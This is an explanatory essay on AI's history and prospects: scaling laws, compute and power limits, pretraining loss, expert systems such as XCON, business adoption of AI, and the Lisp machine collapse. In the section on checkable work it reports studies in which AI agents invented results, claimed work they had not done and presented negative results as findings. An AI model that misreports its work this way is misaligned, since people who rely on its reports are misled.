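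The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined how far Minsky and Papert's book ended neural network research in a 1996 article in Social Studies of Science, which drew on interviews with people from both camps. He argued that the usual story, in which the proofs showed neural networks to be hopeless and everyone left, took shape afterwards. Minsky and Papert's arguments had circulated for years before publication, and some groups had already moved on. The Stanford Research Institute's neural network team had turned to the work that produced the robot Shakey, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had gone into signal processing. A few researchers continued through the 1970s with little money. In Olazaran's account, the book gave the winning side, which wanted programs built on symbols and rules, an authoritative reason for a choice it was already making.

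Hindsight can distort interviews held twenty years after the event, but the dates support Olazaran, since the book can't have caused departures that came before it. The book probably influenced students for longer than it affected existing groups. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely used of the period, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston worked on machine learning and vision, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. In 1986, a widely read paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train the middle layers by passing errors backwards through the network. The theorems were still true but no longer applied to the networks people wanted to build.

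### How scaling laws limit progress

A simple scaling law has the form:

error = floor + a × C^(−k)

Here C is the compute used in pretraining, and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, because some text is unpredictable. The constant a depends on the methods and data, and the exponent k sets how quickly the rest of the error, called the reducible error, shrinks. If k is 0.1, for example, multiplying compute by m multiplies the reducible error by m^(−0.1), so halving that error requires m = 2^10, or about 1,000 times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 1,000, or about a million times the original compute in total.

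The result is very sensitive to the exponent. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 gives an exponent of roughly 0.15 when a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text. With that exponent, a halving takes about 100 times the compute.

A thousandfold increase in compute thus let an old search program look three steps further ahead, and it halves a model's reducible error. Both gains seem small for that much compute. But a slightly better predictor is usually a little better at everything it does, while a search program that gets thirteen steps into a fifteen-step plan has produced nothing useful.

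Better methods lower the constant a, which has the same effect as adding compute. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about seven and a half years. If better methods also multiply the effect of each unit of compute by 2.5 every year, the same increase in effective compute takes less than four years. Whether scaling is running into a limit therefore depends on how long each input can keep multiplying.

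### Chips and electric power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold a year in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second to the third quarter of its 2026 financial year. It shipped about 65% more chips and switched to more powerful ones.

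In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Later in the year, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* put the growth of raw computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If the two figures are comparable, growth in the total stock has also slowed noticeably but is still extremely fast.

Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in a year, because that work depends on more than raw arithmetic. But Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A shortage could slow research, since a company has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. That would be nearly the opposite of what happened in the 1980s, when AI companies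 lost customers.

Electricity supply is harder to multiply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted chips equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would together draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the servers and the buildings. The Decoder noted in January 2026 that this is about twice New York City's consumption. Suppose computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year while chips do 40% more work per watt each year. Power use would rise about 1.9-fold a year, and the chips alone would need around 120 gigawatts by early 2030. The whole United States now uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average.

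Those chips would not all be in one country, but 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and some American voters are now rejecting data centres outright. The present growth rate is therefore unlikely to last into the 2030s, though even with slower growth there would be far more compute each year than the year before.

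### Training text

For a while, text looked like the input that would run out first. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. That year Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Under the DeepMind formula, making the best use of 1,000 times the compute takes about 32 times the text, which would be about 480 trillion tokens.

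Developers can work around a shortage of text by repeating good text, buying private data, having models write new material, or using the extra compute to train a larger model for a somewhat smaller gain. They can also choose the mixture of training data more carefully. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives the amount of code in the training data as an example of the "fairly boring work" that still brings gains. The prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen faster in 2026, which suggests that a shortage of text isn't yet holding back the leading models. But OpenAI measured that error on code, which computers can generate and check far more easily than history or fiction.

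### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, has become the other main source of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Among models that did not reason at length before answering, the top score on the index rose about 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

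Reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write a million tokens while trying to fix a program and get back a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning produced the same gain as using 10 times as much compute on each answer.

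The inefficiency of reinforcement learning hardly mattered at first, because companies spent so little on it that they could increase it tenfold at small cost. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by more than five. Some of the gains since 2024 may therefore have come from a cheap increase that a company can make only once. Chips that are better at running models should make reinforcement learning cheaper, since most of its compute goes to generating the model's attempts.

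The leading developers have kept growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, an increase of about fourfold a year. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending grew about threefold. Both companies' spending grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, which a company can do for several years but not indefinitely. Whether customers will pay for this growth is a separate question from whether the models will improve.

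### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until recently, outsiders had to guess whether pretraining was still improving. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written by its chief scientist. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques harness abilities that come from one simple process, training a program to predict (or equivalently, compress) a very large body of data.

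The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. In Raschka's example, a tester shows the model "I really like" and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, "chocolate". The score is the average over a whole test set, and lower is better. A score of 0.69 means that the model gave the right token a probability of 50% on average, using the geometric mean. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the equivalent probabilities are calculated from them.

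| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

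A scaling law with steadily growing compute predicts the opposite. If compute grows 2.5 times a year and the exponent is 0.1, the reducible error shrinks by about 9% a year, so each year's gain is smaller than the last. So either OpenAI raised its compute unusually quickly, or its methods or data improved, or something about the measurement changed. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart because the published chart shows release dates but not training compute, as Raschka complains.

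The same curve could fit a small or a very large increase in compute, depending on the missing information. With an exponent of 0.1 and no floor, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the compute. With the same exponent and a floor of 0.5, it takes about 95 times. Neither figure is an estimate of what OpenAI did.

The measurement has weaknesses too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but passes on a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The newer scheme packs more characters into each token, which makes each one harder to predict, so an uncorrected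 chart would hide some real progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The change in tokens would not explain why the loss fell so fast during 2026. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the test code, which would make it easier for their successors to predict.

The steep line also covers less than a year. Anthropic has since published its own curve, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows its models' loss also falling over time. This second company's record makes it much less likely that pretraining has stopped working.

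Pretraining loss at OpenAI barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. People who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining was stalling were right, at least about OpenAI. But they were wrong to infer that AI progress would stall too, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning drove progress instead, and pretraining then started to improve again.

### The case for diminishing returns

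An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early stages, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that AI's growth has already begun to slow. They used METR's time-horizon data, which track the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had interpreted these data as showing exponential growth since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead and found that its steepest point had already passed. They also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning each improve along their own curve.

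Their fit dates from February 2026, the month in which METR places the start of OpenAI's faster gains. The best score on the Epoch index has risen from 156 that month to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The index doesn't measure time horizons, and Epoch AI cautions that the latest score is a single data point, but a slowdown that began before February should have appeared by now. Splitting progress into separate curves is the more useful part of their argument because it fits what happened at OpenAI, where gains from one method flattened, another method took over, and total progress kept rising. A third method may not arrive in time when gains from reinforcement learning flatten.

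The sceptics have stronger support from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, and found one in every measure except WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such tasks. If that is right, some recent gains are narrower than they appear from the headline scores, and the tasks companies train on hardest are somewhat like SHRDLU's table of blocks, the limited setting in which that program worked. But today's training covers a very wide range of valuable work, including most kinds of programming, and WeirdML scores are still rising at their earlier rate.

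In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would slow if pretraining stopped improving. He used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and test. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose over time, but only 52% as fast as for the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Progress would therefore continue at roughly half its recent pace without further gains in pretraining, at least for a while. Ivanov is unsure that the figure holds for the leading closed models, and developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

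The strongest evidence against diminishing returns comes from METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase was probably due to AI doing research, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. The evidence covers one company over about a year, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report, but METR had access that outside critics of scaling have not had.

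Even if AI systems could do AI research around the clock, they would still need chips to run experiments. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that doubling the speed of AI development without running short of compute rules out the strongest versions of the argument that compute will limit progress, but doesn't rule out a compute bottleneck later. Many improvements in method also work well only at large scale. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A company that stopped buying compute would find fewer such techniques, though Davidson thinks this would probably slow progress only slightly.

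No one has seen what AI-assisted research can achieve without fast-growing compute, because the supply of compute has more than doubled every year since that research began. In the earlier illustration, compute and methods each improved by a factor of 2.5 each year, and a thousandfold gain took less than four years. With methods alone, it would take seven and a half. On those numbers, a funding downturn that stopped the supply of chips from growing would halve the pace of progress, and would slow it less if AI is already speeding up improvements in its own methods.

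## Why were most expert systems abandoned, and could today's AI systems be?

When general search methods failed to scale, AI researchers turned to writing down what human specialists know, and in the 1980s companies bought the resulting expert systems. Most of the early ones had fallen out of use by 1992. Few had failed at their task; more often, the intended users never accepted them or the people who could maintain them left. Today's models learn from data, which removes most of the work of writing and rewriting rules. But companies still drop many AI projects, and the uses most at risk are those where checking the output takes nearly as long as doing the work.

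### How an expert system worked

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, originally called R1. *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how John McDermott wrote it at Carnegie Mellon for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a minicomputer maker. Digital let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, so nearly every order was different. Customers often left out parts they needed or picked parts that would not work together. Digital had tried several times to automate the checking with ordinary software and failed. XCON completed each order and drew diagrams showing where its roughly 90 components should go.

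The program had a store of rules, a working memory that held facts about the current order, and an interpreter. On each cycle the interpreter compared every rule with the working memory, chose one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. The action changed the working memory, so different rules could apply on the next cycle. If several rules applied at once, the interpreter preferred the most specific. One of XCON's rules, slightly simplified, went like this:

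- IF the current task is putting circuit boards into slots,
- and the program has chosen a board to place,
- and the board is the kind that connects several terminals,
- and the board has no panel space yet,
- and a suitable row of slots has enough room for it,
- THEN switch to the task of checking panel space.

Suppose an order includes such a board. An earlier rule picks the board and records the choice, and another finds a row with enough free slots. All the conditions above now hold, so the program switches tasks before placing the board. Rules about panel space can now apply, and one finds a free panel and reserves it. When no more panel rules apply, the program goes back to placing boards. The board now has panel space, so a different rule puts it into the slots.

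A typical order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, or about 10^477 combinations in total. XCON hardly searched, because its rules contained enough knowledge to pick a correct step each time without backtracking. This avoided the combinatorial explosion as long as somebody had already written the rules that the order needed.

### XCON's rules and their upkeep

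McDermott's prototype had about 250 rules and took roughly three months of one person's work. It could configure simple orders, and he guessed it had about half the knowledge it needed. He then showed its output to Digital's specialists, asked what was wrong, and wrote new rules to fix each problem. Five months later there were about 750 rules, so the special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task. Late in 1979, six specialists checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned details that human configurers did not work out at all.

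Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, gives 480 configuration rules for the first release. The figures may differ because they count different kinds of rules, some of which only manage the order of work.

Digital then had to run the program itself. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI there, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the new maintenance group were engineers with no AI background, and none of them knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Digital later trained people to maintain its expert systems through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), a review of real projects, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) later covered the program's growth.

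| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version that Digital tested and adopted | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over upkeep | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handles every VAX-11 model made in the United States | Polit |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | Configures over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and also the more complex PDP-11 | Bobrow and colleagues |
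| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year | Soloway and colleagues |

Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about 60 a week. According to Haigh, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989. If they had all worked only on XCON, each would have changed about one rule a week.

XCON's rules affected each other. Because the interpreter preferred the more specific rule, a new rule could stop an old one from applying in cases where it used to work. In 1981 McDermott found it straightforward to add knowledge once he had got it out of the specialists. By 1987 XCON had about eight times as many rules. Soloway and colleagues reported that it still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language.

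New products explain only part of the growth. Of the rules Digital added to the original system, Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% to new types of computer and 15% to new jobs, such as laying out cables. The other half refined knowledge the program already had or supplied knowledge it should have had. Even a company whose products never changed would have needed to keep revising its rules for years.

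The upkeep was still worth the money for Digital, which claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts XCON's savings at $25 million. If each of the 59 staff cost $100,000 a year with overheads, upkeep came to about $5.9 million, so even the lower savings estimate was about four times the cost. Both savings figures probably came from Digital, which had AI products to sell.

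But the savings grew with the number of orders, while the cost of upkeep depended mostly on the number of rules. A company with equally complicated products and a tenth of Digital's orders would have saved perhaps $4 million at Digital's higher rate, and lost money. Haigh argues that the software market failed because companies bought programs to automate expertise and then found they had to hire new experts to maintain them, while a shortage of AI specialists was pushing up wages.

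### Was brittleness the cause?

The usual explanation is that companies abandoned expert systems because the systems were brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of their rules. Senator adds that they lacked common sense, could not learn, handled uncertainty badly and cost a lot to build and maintain. If brittleness was the main problem, we would expect companies to have dropped the systems because of bad answers.

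In *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), Grandon Gill used a telephone survey to trace commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive. If all of them were running in 1987, that is a loss of about a fifth of the remaining systems each year. Gill found that most of the short-lived systems ended because users did not accept them, their developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because they missed technical or economic goals.

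Some respondents had presumably built or run the systems, which gave them a reason to blame management before their own program. Gill's distinction between technical and managerial causes is also hard to apply. When a developer leaves, the program is abandoned only if nobody else can maintain it, and that depends partly on how it is written. XCON met its technical goals in 1987 but was also getting harder to change. An engineer would call that a technical problem, but a manager who shut down such a system after losing two maintainers would probably have called it a staffing problem.

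Brittleness mattered mostly because it made expert systems hard to maintain. Each unfamiliar case required another rule and someone who knew how to write it, and many companies eventually ran out of such people. Gill's result rules out the simpler explanation that companies switched the programs off after discovering that they gave wrong answers.

Other evidence supports Gill on the importance of users. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal recommended in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (1995) that managers shape users' expectations and find out how a system would affect their jobs. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost cancelled XCON three times because people expected an "instant expert" and the early version kept making mistakes.

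But expert systems did not disappear. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97% of the papers it drew on had appeared since 1986, when the boom was about to end. Companies like to publish their successes, so these records are poor evidence of how often systems failed. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations and found that they used the technology very little, and often in routine roles.

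Gill notes that the expert systems market, predicted to be worth $4 billion, turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. Start-ups had sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, which customers were supposed to add. Senator explains that this business could not last because acquiring the rules was the main cost, and customers still had to pay it. Many projects also automated only a small part of a job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's working day, so a program that diagnosed well saved doctors little time. Rule processing survived as a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies, but firms that had bought Lisp machines to run expert systems were left with expensive workstations that few people wanted.

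### How today's systems compare

A language model learns from text, so nobody has to interview a specialist for every rule. The most ambitious attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to write enough for the program to learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that Cyc now has 30 million rules and that Lenat's original vision never came true. A model developer also spreads the cost of training over millions of customers, while each buyer of an expert system shell had to pay for its own rules.

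Learning from data makes individual errors harder to fix. When XCON made a mistake, its maintainers could trace the chain of rules that led to it and change one. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters that people can hardly examine. A company that finds an error can give the model better instructions, have it read a relevant document first, or add a separate check, but it can't be sure the error won't come back in a slightly different case.

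Today's models handle unfamiliar cases much better than expert systems did, since they can usually make a reasonable attempt at a question that nobody foresaw. But their failures can be hard to see. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gave each of nine leading AI agents fifteen research directions from scientists at US national laboratories and asked for a follow-up paper on each direction. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, which was a high standard. But 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The integrity failures are more worrying for a business, because invented results in a fluent report can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a mistake in an XCON order would show up when the factory tried to build the computer.

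Upkeep has partly moved from the customer to the supplier. When Digital released a new disk drive, its staff had to add and change rules. A company that uses a language model can add the new manual to the documents the model reads. New models also bring improvements that the customer did not have to write, though they can change behaviour it relied on. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT overnight, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. Businesses that build on a model have to retest their instructions and data connections each time they switch models, but this is far less work than changing 60 rules a week.

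Companies need fewer rare specialists as a result. Employees can ask a model questions in plain English without a nine-month apprenticeship, and engineers connect models to company data using ordinary programming languages. The scarce people now are those who know a subject well enough to notice wrong answers, and most companies already employ them. But companies depend much more on outside suppliers. Digital could keep XCON running whatever happened to the AI industry, whereas a company that rents a model needs its supplier, or a competitor with a similar model, to stay in business.

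### Adoption, productivity and abandoned projects

Estimates of AI use vary widely with the survey question. Senator cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that 78% of organisations use AI. That figure comes from a McKinsey survey that counted any organisation using AI in at least one function. When the US Census Bureau asked a large sample of firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, 9.7% said yes in August 2025, up from 3.7% two years earlier. Both surveys show fast growth, but at that point most American firms, especially small ones, had not built AI into their main work.

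Studies of individual tasks have found gains in some jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, with the biggest gains among novices. But METR found in 2025 that sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they later believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this probably understated the gain, because many programmers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI.

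By early 2026, the gains had barely shown up in company accounts. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that about 70% of firms used AI and that more than 80% had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives' guesses are a crude measure, and models were much weaker for part of that period. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a modest gain compared with what AI companies predict.

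The most widely quoted evidence of failure is the claim, repeated by Senator, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. The researchers reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey answers from senior managers at four industry conferences. For each type of tool, they estimated the share of organisations that had reached each stage of adoption.

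| Stage | General chatbots | Tools built for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put into use | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is the share of all organisations that had not put a task-specific tool into successful use, including the 80% that had never piloted one. Among those that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%, compared with 20% for general chatbots. The researchers counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. This is a demanding test, but it depends on what people chose to say in interviews. People at a few conferences are not a random sample either, and NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, the kind of system the report recommends. The figures support the weaker claim that in early 2025 most custom AI tools did not get past the trial stage.

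The same report found that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. In Gill's survey, managers bought expert systems that users rejected. In this report, workers were using AI before their managers had paid for it, so rejection by users is a much weaker cause of failure today, at least for general chatbots.

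In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier, and the average company scrapped 46% of its trial projects before they went into use. The survey measured something different from Gill's study, which followed systems that were already commercial applications. A trial with a language model can take a few weeks of work, so companies can start many and keep a few. An expert system needed months of interviews with specialists before it did anything useful, and by then its owner had spent a lot on it.

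Few companies have replaced whole jobs with AI. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any 2022 job from start to finish. Senator makes a similar point about doctors and diagnosis. But while an expert system helped with one small part of one job, a language model can help with several parts of most office jobs, so a company that drops one use often has others left.

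### Work that a computer can check

AI agents have been most reliable where a computer can check the result. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that sixteen copies of the company's Claude model, working in parallel, had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines for the programming language C for just under $20,000. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and this one could build the Linux operating system. The agents could check their results against large test suites and an established compiler, though their compiler produced slower code than the established one. Still, the work would have taken a skilled programmer months at the least. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. A person had to step in once because the agent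 forgot where it had stored some credentials, and the researchers judged that this was avoidable.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. They base this partly on a test that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the papers graded its results as they would a conference submission and gave them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

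The agents' records show why. They proposed research directions much like the human researchers' own, but tested them on small, hand-made or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of the model budget. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never accepted them, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second model from a different company, tried on one of the questions, failed in nearly the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the question their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. But the unspent budget and the abandoned aims do not depend on the graders' judgment.

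METR found a similar pattern in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and it may take years to tell whether a new research direction is good.

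The gap also appears in ordinary use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that people extrapolate from benchmark scores. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. They were converted from scores on a general index, not measured by METR, and Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But a company deciding whether to keep paying for an AI system should care more about the figures from real work.

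Checking agents' work by computer seems to make them more honest as well as more capable. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing each other's. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, and most experiments used models small enough that anyone could rerun the work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Welleck, by contrast, found invented results, and the ledger and rerunnable code probably explain much of the difference. The agents still had few new ideas.

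The time it takes to check an AI agent's work affects whether a company should keep using it. Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and the person does the work by hand whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 2 hours, the average time is 2 hours plus half of 10, or 7 hours, so the agent saves 3. If checking takes 6 hours, the average is 11 hours, and the company would be better off without the agent. The agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand.

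Automatic tests can check much software almost instantly, so an agent that succeeds one time in five can still be worth running. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of experts' time to grade each research paper, and with that much checking even a fairly good agent may save nothing. A company that had to cut its AI spending would therefore probably keep its coding agents and drop the systems that write strategy papers, legal advice or research plans, unless those were reliable enough that people no longer checked every line.

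## Why did the Lisp machine market collapse, and could cheaper technology do the same now?

In the late 1980s, laboratories and companies stopped buying Lisp machines, workstations built to run AI's main programming language, Lisp, because ordinary workstations had become good enough at the same work and cost much less. Buyers abandon a specialised product, even if it is still better, when its advantage is worth less to them than the extra price. The same risk now faces companies that sell access to AI models and, in a different way, the chip maker Nvidia. The whole field would suffer only if falling prices removed the money that pays for new models and data centres.

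### What a Lisp machine did

Lisp stores almost everything as lists, including its own programs. Each element of a list is a pair of pointers, one to an item and one to the rest of the list. Programs constantly create and discard lists, so the computer has to keep finding memory that is no longer in use, which is called garbage collection. A variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer also has to check each value's type before using it.

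The computers of the 1970s did this badly. The PDP-10, a common machine in AI laboratories, packed two 18-bit pointers into one 36-bit word, so a program could address only 262,144 words, or about 1.2 megabytes. Researchers also had to share computers. Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, recalls fifteen people at MIT's AI laboratory using one machine with two megabytes of memory.

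MIT started designing a better machine in 1974. It gave each user a whole computer, with room for much larger programs. In the original 32-bit design, four bits of every word were a tag recording what kind of value the other 28 held. An ordinary computer needed extra instructions to check that two values were numbers before adding them, while a Lisp machine could check the tags as part of the addition. Compiled programs were also shorter. One small program took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the prototype, according to *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT case study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues.

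The software was at least as attractive. Programmers could pause a running program, change it and resume it, using windows and a mouse when most people worked on text-only terminals. Russell Noftsker, who ran the leading manufacturer, Symbolics, and so had an interest in selling the machines, claimed that they made developers ten times as productive.

Weinreb, who co-founded Symbolics, divides its customers into people who wrote software on the machines and people who only ran other people's programs. The company did well with the first group, mostly universities and corporate research laboratories, many with DARPA money. Companies also used the machines to analyse stock trades, schedule airlines and assess loan applications, according to *The Lisp Machine*. American Express ran a program on them that helped staff decide whether to approve credit card purchases. But only one software company,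 ICAD, built a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines.

### The rise and fall of Symbolics

Noftsker and a group drawn largely from MIT founded Symbolics in 1980. The company sold its first machine in 1981 and went public in November 1984. By 1986, according to Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), the market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

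| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years. Training and consulting doubled but were still too small to make up the difference. *Re* (Horton, 1988), an online message that reprints an article from an engineering newspaper, puts the loss for fiscal 1987 at more than $25 million.

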